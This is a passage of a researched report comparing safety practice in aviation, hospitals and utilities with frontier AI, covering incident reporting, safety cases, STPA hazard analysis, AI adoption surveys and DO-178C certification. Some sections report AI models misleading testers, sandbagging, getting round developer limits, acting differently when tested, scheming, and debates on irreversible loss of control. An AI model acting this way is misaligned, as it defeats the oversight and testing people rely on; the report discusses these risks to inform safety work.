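- Training by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators.
- No standards exist for AI incidents, so reports will be unreliable until someone writes them.
- The RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, which cheaper reporting systems and stronger rules on conflicts of interest could offset.

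As evidence of the danger from open models, Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The demonstration shows that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how often hospitals or utilities will face it. Reporting along the whole chain would also be difficult in practice, because some of the new duties would fall on the deployers with the fewest specialists, and a hospital that never checks its model's alarms will have little to report.

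### What a late adopter can gain by waiting

Even a hospital that tests nothing can benefit from waiting. After criticism of its sepsis model, Epic announced that it would tune the new version to each hospital's patients, so a late buyer could get a better product than early buyers did. Late buyers can also read about earlier buyers' mistakes. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems that are dropping tools, including Baptist Health's virtual navigator and Renown's AI cameras for detecting falls, because patients ignored them or Epic made them redundant.

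These are good reasons to wait, but they have limits. Hospitals notice quickly when patients ignore a tool, but if a model misses sick people unnoticed, they may never report regretting it. A product also matures only while it stays much the same. If the vendor replaces the language model inside it, some of what earlier users learned may no longer apply. The hospitals least able to test AI may also not be waiting. In the 2025 survey, small rural "critical access" hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive AI, but they showed no statistically significant lag in generative AI.

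Dated test records could show whether a hospital delayed adoption to run tests or because it lacked money. They would be stronger evidence if they showed that a result changed a decision, such as by leading the hospital to refuse a purchase or set a new threshold, and that staff tested again after the vendor's next update. If late adopters learn from others, they should also have fewer failures than early adopters had with the same product, and should rarely repeat published failures.

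The closest existing evidence suggests that both kinds of hospital exist. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals already using generative AI in 2024 with those planning to start within a year. Hospitals that ran all three kinds of local check on most of their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be in the early group than hospitals that ran one, and hospitals that ran none were also less likely to be in it. Everson and colleagues think the second wave may combine cautious hospitals that have a record of testing with hospitals that have little experience of it. Hospitals further behind looked more like late importers. Among predictive AI users, 52% of those with no local checks had no plans to start within a year or did not know, compared with 20% of those with all three. The survey asked only about checks on predictive models, so it does not show whether any of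 these hospitals tested the generative tools they bought.

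## The case that these practices do not fit frontier AI

Sceptics argue that frontier developers could not copy much of even the most careful AI testing done by hospitals, airlines and utilities, because the practices rely on features of aircraft, reactors and drugs that AI models lack. They point to five differences, and the replies to some are much better than to others.

### Testing without a specification

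An engineer tests an aircraft part against a specification that states the loads it must bear. A general-purpose model has no equivalent specification, because its developer sells it for drafting letters, writing code and any other job a customer thinks of. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, contrasts these models with narrow tools for predicting crime. Developers of those tools had to define the task first, so researchers could then measure how well the tools did it. A police force can start using a general-purpose model without defining a task, so any testing is optional and happens after the system is already in use.

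Dobbe (2025) goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, arguing that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how people, organisations and equipment together produce accidents. In Dobbe's view, safety depends on where and how people use a model, so nobody can build it into the model alone.

One answer is to specify the use instead of the model. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) did this for image generators in *From Silos to Systems*. They found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, so they looked at how an artist makes and publishes one kind of output, such as a storyboard for a video. In that process, people control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. A hospital could likewise specify what a model must do when it drafts discharge notes. This works well for a deployer with one job in mind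 but helps the developer much less, because the developer would need a specification for every job, including those its customers have not thought of yet.

### Components that may act against instructions

When engineers estimate the failure rate of a part such as a turbine blade from repeated tests, they assume that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That assumption fails for an AI agent that can tell a test from real use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists among AI's distinctive features the possibility that a model will conceal dangerous abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, or get round the limits its developer sets. The incidents of 2026 made misbehaving agents harder to dismiss as a hypothetical problem.

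Organisations do have experience with people who may turn against them. A bank limits what any one employee can do alone and watches for misuse, rather than trying to prove that each employee is honest. A developer can restrict and monitor an agent in much the same way. This seems a good reply, but it borrows from security rather than aircraft certification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases apart, despite efforts to combine them. So the older sectors may have no finished method for a component that is both equipment and a possible adversary.

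### Models that change within months

Airlines fly the same aircraft design for years, so what investigators learn from one failure protects many later flights. An AI developer may replace a model before anyone has finished investigating it. Users can also make a model more capable without changing the model itself. *Beyond Training* describes how they do this by sampling many answers, letting the model reason for longer, or giving it tools and a memory. The EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act focus on training instead. The EU's act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

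Findings about how one model behaves go out of date quickly, and a review that takes a year may describe a product nobody uses any more. Some lessons still apply to later models. For example, if an inquiry finds that nobody had the authority to stop a faulty agent, the company can fix that before it deploys the next one.

### Failures that outsiders cannot see

Air traffic controllers, passengers and other pilots may notice an aircraft in trouble, and a crash is hard to hide. But if an AI agent misbehaves on its developer's own computers, perhaps only a few employees will know. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some commitments had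 weakened over time, and without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, an outsider could not easily tell whether a company had sensibly revised a commitment or backed away from it.

The evidence in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) is ambiguous in the same way. The paper compares AI developers with NASA, the US nuclear regulator and Boeing, using the idea that organisations gradually come to treat departures from safe practice as normal. It acknowledges that its evidence, such as safety researchers leaving and developers rewriting their safety policies, also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. It also notes, in AI's favour, that people working on AI safety are far more aware of these risks than the three older organisations were at a comparable stage.

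The reply is that aviation had to create much of its visibility, by collecting confidential reports of near misses that nobody on the ground saw. AI services already keep many records. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and finds that 15 use technology that major providers already run commercially. For example, Google's cloud platform keeps prompts and responses from certain models for 60 days, regardless of the developer's own retention policy, so a second company holds evidence of what those models did. But running an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such records, and a developer that uses its own model internally decides who may read the logs.

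### Failures that might happen only once

Aviation became safe gradually, through many failures. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the fatal accident rate as 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. The industry survived these accidents and could learn from them. Some of the AI failures that people fear, such as a permanent loss of human control, would leave nobody able to learn from them.

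Yudkowsky (2026) makes this argument most forcefully in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. One of his examples is Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced those 11 months. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence would be worse, because researchers can experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and then have to trust that the results hold for AI that could.

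Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, replies that people can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI that attempts to seize power. The moon landing worked the first time because engineers had practised in similar settings with less at stake. Carlsmith accepts that the core of the worry is whether AI allows such practice at all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called this a quantitative disagreement about how far lessons from weaker systems carry over. That seems right, but neither side has measured how far they do.

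Incident reports are still useful for reducing failures that can recur thousands of times, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. For irreversible failures, regulators would have to rely on methods that find a danger before it hurts anyone.

### What comparisons with other sectors have found

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology are often less interested in copying nuclear institutions than their critics suppose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They cover the technology's early development, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz grants the usual objections to the analogy: AI is software rather than a physical material, it advances faster, private companies dominate it, outsiders struggle to verify what anyone is doing, and governments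 disagree about the risks.

But Hatz finds the comparison useful in three ways despite these differences. First, it supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states. Second, it offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and an AI proposal that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Third, it makes ambitious ideas for AI sound less outlandish, because statesmen once seriously discussed equally ambitious plans for atomic energy.

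None of those uses requires a nuclear inspection scheme to work on software. The works on domestic safety regulation do propose borrowing more directly from nuclear power and aviation, and Hatz calls this group quite optimistic. But their optimism is weak evidence of a good fit, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI. An article that only argued against the comparison would not have qualified.

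*Beyond Training* looks for lessons in banking, drug safety and aviation, and finds that none exactly matches AI in use. Training a frontier model happens in a few large facilities, a little like enriching uranium. Using it involves enormous numbers of small requests to many providers, which is more like moving money. Banks already identify customers and report suspicious transactions across more than 200 jurisdictions, so checks on that scale are feasible. But these checks contain evasion only with the help of international bodies that coordinate governments. An AI scheme without such bodies would face the same evasion and have no way to respond.

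Drug surveillance adds the principle of monitoring a product while people use it, and aviation adds protected reporting and independent investigation. The lessons are partial because each system solves a different part of the problem: identifying users, spotting rare but severe harms, or learning from failures.

### How frontier safety cases depart from established practice

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have taken the name and basic idea of safety cases but left out much of the method. Safety cases seem to be the clearest example of AI developers borrowing a practice from regulated sectors. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

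Their main complaint is about timing. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Most of the frontier AI work concentrates on the decision to release a model, and the argument for safety is that tests found no dangerous behaviour. An aero engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and bird-strike tests are one step among many in that process. The equivalent decisions for a frontier model would include what goes into the training data and which training methods to use.

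Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how the arguments are built. One published template cites test results as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. Another influential paper recommends reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, an approach that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected.

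This criticism faults AI researchers for borrowing too little, so it only partly supports the poor-fit view. Feakins and colleagues expect several tools to transfer, including hazard logs, which track each danger and who is dealing with it. They would also have a named person accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported cutting the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, and established practice would require someone to formally accept the remaining risk.

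They are more doubtful about formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its requirements, because engineers already struggle to apply them to much simpler programs. AI also lacks the industry standards from which other fields derive their safety requirements. Risks are usually rated by combining their probability with their severity, but this doesn't work for human extinction, because even a negligible probability then gives an unlimited risk.

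### A trial of one method from safety engineering

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) offers a more direct test of whether safety engineering transfers. Leveson and Thomas developed it for complex systems in which every component can work as designed and the whole can still cause harm. It has four steps, which Rismani and colleagues applied to a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies:

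1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a baby's death, the hazards that could cause them, and the boundary of the system.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with instructions running down and feedback running up.
3. For each instruction, they ask whether it could be unsafe if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short.
4. They work out why that might happen. A doctor who does not understand an alarm might order the wrong test, for instance. Each such scenario leads to a safety requirement.

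Rismani and colleagues also analysed an insulin-dosing system and the image generators. Every step of STPA worked, with changes. An alert normally advises a doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alert in effect controls the doctor, and the diagram has to show both arrangements. They also had to add a cause that STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards.

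*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published scenario in which an agent does supervised research inside a frontier AI company. Some of the causes it identified were technical, such as a software fault and the lack of any check that a safeguard had worked. Others were human or organisational. Security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown against research managers, and pressure for quick results might conflict with security rules. The scenario's safety-case sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive, had not made all of these causes explicit.

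STPA addresses several of the sceptics' objections. Analysts begin with losses, so they do not need to specify everything the model can do or wait for an accident. They can also reuse much of the diagram when the model changes. But the trial was small. Mylius followed one of six losses and one of 18 hazards, and examined four unsafe actions in detail. The method does not produce probabilities, and Mylius recommends a pilot inside an AI company to find out how much it would cost and whether it finds more than current methods do. The nearest evidence is a Google pilot on the reliability of ordinary online services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This at least suggests that a fast-moving software company can spare the staff time to use the method.

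It is also unclear how well analysts can imagine what a very capable agent might try. They need accurate information from inside the company too, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) shows how that information can go wrong. It applies STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors.

### What each practice presupposes

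Practices that need a specification fit frontier AI worst. These include formal proof and aviation's software rules, which call for checking a program against written requirements. A frontier developer cannot run such a check on a general-purpose model as a whole. Local validation also needs a specification, but only for one job, and a hospital or utility can write that specification itself.

Hazard logs, incident and near-miss reports, change logs and signatures for residual risk need only honest records. STPA is close to this group, since it depends mainly on an accurate account of how the company works. None of these requires anybody to predict every use of a model or explain its inner workings. The scores from Stelling and colleagues are consistent with this division. A developer that adopted the best commitment any developer made on each criterion would have scored 75% for governance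 but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. One explanation they offer is that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. The scores cover companies' written commitments, and the companies' conduct may be better or worse.

Honesty is difficult to check from outside, so independent investigations and the more demanding audits need an outsider with access to staff, logs and the model itself. Protected reporting also needs an outsider, a role NASA fills in aviation. For models that a company hosts, the main obstacles are a lack of legal powers and expertise. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time an investigator arrives, so it would have to preserve the version involved and its logs.

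## Are regulated sectors late to adopt AI, and is regulation the reason?

The borrowing view and the late-importer view both assume that aviation, healthcare and utilities adopt AI later than other sectors. US data support this for transport as a whole, though not necessarily for airlines. Utilities are a little below the national average and healthcare is slightly above it. Finance, which also has many regulators, is near the top.

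### Adoption sector by sector

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks American employers every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In the round that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8% said yes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI* breaks the answers down by sector:

| Sector | Used AI in the past two weeks | Expect to use it within six months |
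|---|---|---|
| Information (software, publishing, broadcasting) | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Healthcare and social assistance | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| All firms | 19.8% | 22.8% |
| Utilities | 16.4% | 21.6% |
| Manufacturing | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| Retail | 14.3% | 16.8% |
| Construction | 12.3% | 15.0% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 7.6% | 9.6% |

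Goldschlag, who analysed the survey for the Economic Innovation Group, puts the standard error of a sector's figure at about 1 to 3 percentage points. Utilities could therefore be level with the average firm or well below it. Transport is clearly behind, but the category groups airlines with trucking companies and warehouses, and it counts a haulier with two trucks the same as a national airline. The 7.6% is therefore weak evidence about aviation.

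The utilities' figure is close to the national rate of 17.3% in November 2025, which would put utilities roughly half a year behind the average firm. Their lag behind the information sector is harder to estimate because information firms were already far ahead when the current series began.

The series is short because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The old question covered AI used "in producing goods or services". The new one covers AI used in "any of its business functions", so a clinic that uses a chatbot only for its accounts now counts as a user. Goldschlag gives 10% for September 2025 on the old wording and 17.3% two months later on the new one. Most of that rise comes from the change in wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

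The new wording also changed how far apart sectors appeared. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) found that it raised the measured adoption rate by 10.6 percentage points in professional services (a 47% increase) and 7.5 points in manufacturing (a 159% increase). Those figures imply that the rate in professional services was nearly five times that in manufacturing under the old question and less than three times under the new one. Older charts probably also made other sectors that do physical work look further behind than they were.

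A second break came on 19 October 2026, when the survey's questions began using the term "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", following an executive order. The share of firms answering "do not know" was 10–11% in late 2025 and has since reached 13.9%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that no one has established a link between the increase and the new name. Comparisons are safer if they use only figures from before the change.

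### Why three surveys give 18%, 41% and 78%

Allen compares three surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI.

All three could be right at once. Imagine ten firms, nine of which have ten workers each and no AI. The tenth has 910 workers, and 400 of them use a chatbot. Then 10% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that uses it. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95% of all firms but employ about 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 workers employ 56%.

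Allen thinks these differences in what the surveys count are probably the biggest reason for the gap, but later evidence suggests that they leave much of it unexplained. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) reweighted the Census survey's answers by employment, and the share rose from 18% to 32%, still far short of 78%.

Some of the remainder may come from differences in who answers and what they count as use. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, but they may also feel pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency. A firm that reports using AI may also use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives' own use averaged an hour and a half a week. The Census survey has a different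 weakness, since only about 10% of the businesses it approached for its AI supplement replied.

None of these surveys measures the share of patients, passengers or customers whose safety depends on an AI system, which would be the most useful number for oversight.

### What large utilities tell their investors

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score large listed companies from 1 to 5, based on every paragraph about AI in the annual reports they must file with the US securities regulator. In 2025, 48% of utilities got the lowest score, compared with 18% of all the companies.

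The half of America's big utilities that received the lowest score may still use AI. The study's table labels a score of 1 "No Mention", but a company also gets a 1 if it mentions AI only in connection with competitors or the industry, or if it describes AI as a risk or a future need without evidence of current use. A utility that warned investors about AI-assisted hackers but didn't mention its own use of AI would score 1, even if its engineers were using it.

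Managers also leave out of annual reports whatever they think investors will not care about, and a monopoly supplier has less reason than a software company to advertise its AI. Still, the scores match other measures reasonably well across industries, with a correlation of 0.76 with the Census survey. Utilities are probably behind, but the 48% is the share of companies whose filings showed no adoption, and some of those companies may use AI without reporting it.

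The percentages correspond to 31 utilities. Fifteen scored 1, four were exploring AI, and eleven had built it into particular products or operations without stressing any financial effect. One used AI at production scale. None had reached the top score, which is for companies where AI is central to strategy and finances.

Large transport companies look quite different from the Census average for their sector. Only two of 13 got the lowest score, and three were in the top two categories. Yu and colleagues quote a filing from FedEx, which was testing AI-guided robots that sort small packages. The Census figure for transport may therefore reflect small hauliers more than large carriers.

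### Healthcare is no longer plainly late

The share of healthcare businesses using AI to produce goods or services more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna 2026, Minneapolis Fed). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the sector using the newer wording of the survey question. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, the last round before the "Super Intelligence" change, 27.6% of healthcare and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms. The difference in any one round is within the survey's error, but healthcare was ahead in all 26 rounds from November 2025 to November 2026. Its lead shrank from an average of 2.9 points in the first 12 weeks to 1.8 points between July and October.

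Healthcare may never have fully deserved its reputation for slow AI adoption. Eastwood's *The who, what, and where of AI adoption in America* describes a study of early adoption in which AI use clustered in industries including manufacturing and healthcare.

Hospitals moved early on generative AI as well. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that, in the 2024 survey Everson and colleagues analysed, 31.5% of hospitals had it built into their patient records system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Among all American firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI to produce goods or services peaked at about 14% in mid-2025. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a gap that large suggests hospitals are not late adopters. The hospital survey also found that 43.7% had no plans, expected to wait five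 years or did not know, so the sector includes some very slow organisations too.

Two other measures make healthcare look slower. One is the Ramp AI Index, which tracks what companies pay AI suppliers through a corporate card and bill-payment service. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) ranks healthcare below manufacturing and retail on this index, the reverse of the Census order. But the index misses AI features built into other software, and hospitals often get their AI through their records system.

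The other measure is what workers report. In a Census household survey in March 2026, healthcare workers reported less AI use at work than people in other occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). Healthcare businesses can still be ahead of the average, because a doctors' practice counts as a user if one person drafts letters with AI. Within the sector, nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

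### Staff who start before their employers

In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries. In the EU countries they covered, 65% had used generative AI at work, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The corresponding figures were 55% and 36% in the UK, and 70% and 32% in the US.

The figures for AI of any kind show the same thing in healthcare and transport:

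| Public employees | Use AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, EU | 66% | 12% |
| Healthcare, UK | 58% | 33% |
| Healthcare, US | 75% | 38% |
| Infrastructure and transport, UK | 61% | 30% |
| Infrastructure and transport, US | 81% | 28% |

The figures in both columns are probably too high, because Esnaashari and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and 64% of respondents were under 40. The two transport rows cover only a few dozen people each. The gap between the columns is more believable than the figures themselves, since the same people answered both questions, though some may not have known about tools their employer had approved. The survey ran in March 2025, so some of these employers will have adopted AI since.

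Private firms show a smaller gap. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports Census supplement findings that employees used AI for work tasks in 22.6% of American firms and that 17.9% of firms used it in a business function. In the UK, mid-2026 figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) show that 55% of employees used AI for work or education and 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used it.

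Most of this use is office work. More than 70% of the public employees who used generative AI wrote emails with it, and dealing directly with the public was among the least common uses. So when a hospital or water company officially reports that it does not use AI, that is weak evidence about whether its staff rely on chatbots for paperwork, but better evidence about equipment that staff cannot install themselves. The interviews at Australian infrastructure operators were consistent with this.

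### Finance is regulated and fast

Finance is evidence against the claim that regulation makes sectors slow to adopt AI. Supervisors examine banks continually and expect them to validate their models, yet finance is well above the national average in the Census survey and second only to the information sector on the Ramp index. In the survey of individuals that Allen uses, 63% of finance workers used generative AI at work, the highest of the five industries compared. The share of financial firms using AI in their products or services rose by 127% in the year to September 2025, while most of the other industries were slowing down.

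Hotels and restaurants are at the low end of the Census table, with only 8.4% of firms using AI, even though they need no regulator's permission to use a chatbot.

However, finance has adopted AI widely but rarely at scale. In the scores from Yu and colleagues, 11 of 13 banks had AI in particular products or operations, one used it at production scale and none had reached the top score. Healthcare equipment and services companies were further along, with 11 of 35 in the top two categories, though that group includes device makers and insurers as well as hospital chains. Regulation might be slowing banks' move from trials to full use, or banks might not yet have found full use worthwhile.

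Banks can also use most models without the pre-use approval that aircraft and many diagnostic devices need. Finance is therefore evidence against the broad claim that regulation causes slow adoption, but the narrower claim that pre-use approval causes it could still be true.

### Other reasons for the lag

Firms seldom cite the law as their reason for not using AI. Among American businesses with no plans to use it, 61.6% told the Census Bureau that AI did not apply to them, 22.0% did not know enough about what it could do and 20.7% had privacy concerns. Only 6.9% cited cost and 2.8% legal restrictions. In the UK, the ONS found that regulation was a less common barrier than lack of expertise, which had delayed adoption at about 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees. Regulation came up somewhat more in another UK survey, published by the consultancy Technopolis Group, where firms frequently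 mentioned unclear rules, but lack of need and lack of skills still came first.

These answers cover all kinds of business, including so many small shops and builders that the few utilities have little effect on the totals. They may also understate regulation's influence. A power company might never have considered AI for its control room because it assumes no regulator would allow it, and it could then truthfully tick "not applicable".

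The nature of the work explains more of the pattern. Among American firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and 41% in IT. Bonney and colleagues list production, distribution and sourcing among the least common uses. Utilities mainly produce and distribute power, and they do little sales work by comparison. The sectors at the bottom of the Census table mostly do transport, construction or service work, and some are regulated much more closely than others.

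Firm size matters less than industry. In the Census survey, 37.3% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 19.0% of those with fewer than five. Size must account for some of transport's low figure, but in the Ramp data, adoption differs more between industries than between size groups. Size also cannot explain why the large utilities in the S&P 500 trail other companies in the index.

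Old equipment is a more likely cause of slow adoption in utilities. Garcia Luna thinks adoption depends on how far a firm has digitised its work and how much data it has. The Australian operators' databases from the 1980s are a fair example of the problem. No cross-sector survey has measured this problem, so it is hard to say how much of the adoption gap it explains.

The damage a mistake could do also slows adoption, and it is the cause hardest to separate from regulation. Yu and colleagues cite economic models by Acemoglu and Lensman in which a society should adopt a new technology more slowly when a failure could do great damage, because waiting lets people learn about the risks. An airline has reason to be careful with AI in the cockpit even without a regulator, since a crash could ruin the company. Liability has a similar effect, and Garcia Luna suggests that it is one reason businesses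 seldom hand legal and compliance work to AI.

Both explanations predict ordinary use of AI in the office and very little in the control room, which is roughly what the evidence shows. A researcher would have to compare the same job under different rules to tell them apart. For example, they could compare how widely a tool for spotting power line faults is used in a country that requires approval for it and in one that doesn't. The adoption surveys don't allow that comparison because they record only one answer per company.

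## What must be shown before AI is used in aircraft, clinics and power systems

Regulators in these sectors approve particular products and uses rather than AI in general, so similar models can face years of review for one use and none for another. A neural network that advises airline pilots needs acceptance from the FAA or EASA before it is used in flight, while a chatbot that drafts a hospital's discharge notes usually needs no regulatory approval. When approval is required, the regulator mostly reviews evidence that the maker produced.

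### How engineers trace aircraft software

Makers of aircraft software normally win approval by following DO-178C, an industry standard that both the FAA and EASA accept. They start by asking what would happen if the software failed. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five categories of failure, from "catastrophic", which could mean losing the aircraft, to "no effect". Each category has a matching assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

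Most of the objectives concern linking each requirement to code and tests. A high-level requirement might call for a warning when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers turn it into low-level requirements, such as how often to read the altimeter and how many low readings in a row should trigger the warning. A programmer writes a few lines of code for each, and a tester checks what happens at 499, 500 and 501 feet.

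Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* explains that at levels A to C, engineers must be able to trace the requirements down to the code, to find anything the programmers forgot, and the code back up to the requirements, to find anything nobody asked for. At level D, they need to trace only to the high-level requirements.

Testers also measure coverage, which is how much of the code their tests ran. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every branch. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a line never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

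### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A neural network has high-level requirements like any other software, and ordinary code runs it, but the low-level requirements that would normally connect the two are missing. The network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the outputs matched examples. No engineer wrote a requirement for any individual weight, and nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, concludes that the designer can neither derive the low-level requirements nor show that they cover the high-level ones.

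Test coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage, because every neuron helps process every input. They are engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, companies that want to sell such systems, yet they conclude that the traditional methods are not enough by themselves.

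The FAA does not think it needs new law for networks that stay fixed after training. Its regulations already require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, and that requirement covers these networks. But makers do not yet have an accepted way to show that a network complies.

### Why testing alone cannot fill the gap

A maker might hope to skip the chain and simply test the finished network for long enough. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the maker must test for so long that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

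e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

With λ at one per billion hours, T is about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and one failure along the way would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. The targets for less serious failures are easier to reach:

| Effect of the failure | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running non-stop |
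|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |

A hundred test rigs could finish the last of these in about four months.

The calculation also favors the maker because it assumes that the tests resemble real flights and that the software never changes. Strictly, a retrained network is a new system with no test hours, unless the maker can argue that the old hours still count. An agent that behaves differently when it detects a test would violate the first assumption.

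Aviation engineers therefore rely on evidence about the software's design and how they built it, rather than trying to prove a failure rate. They also arrange the aircraft so that one failure does limited damage. Adding backup software helps less than one might expect. Two copies of one neural network would share every fault, and writing the programs separately doesn't fully solve the problem. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

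Another option is a simple conventional backup that monitors the network and overrides it when its output leaves safe limits. The FAA is researching this approach, and asks why the backup shouldn't be the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. A possible answer is that the backup is safe but inefficient, which is acceptable only if it doesn't have to override the network very often.

Process evidence has its own weakness, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of objectives a team has met. People in aviation trust the method largely because software built this way has a long service record. A frontier AI developer could copy the paperwork immediately but would have no such record.

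### What aviation regulators propose in late 2026

EASA is writing general standards first, while the FAA is learning from individual applications. EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels by how much it leaves people to do. Level 0 AI only processes information, Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI can take decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention.

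In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which cover AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not replied to the comments in September, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to each part of aviation. In June EASA (2026) put out for comment a concept paper that extends its technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, but the paper is not a rule.

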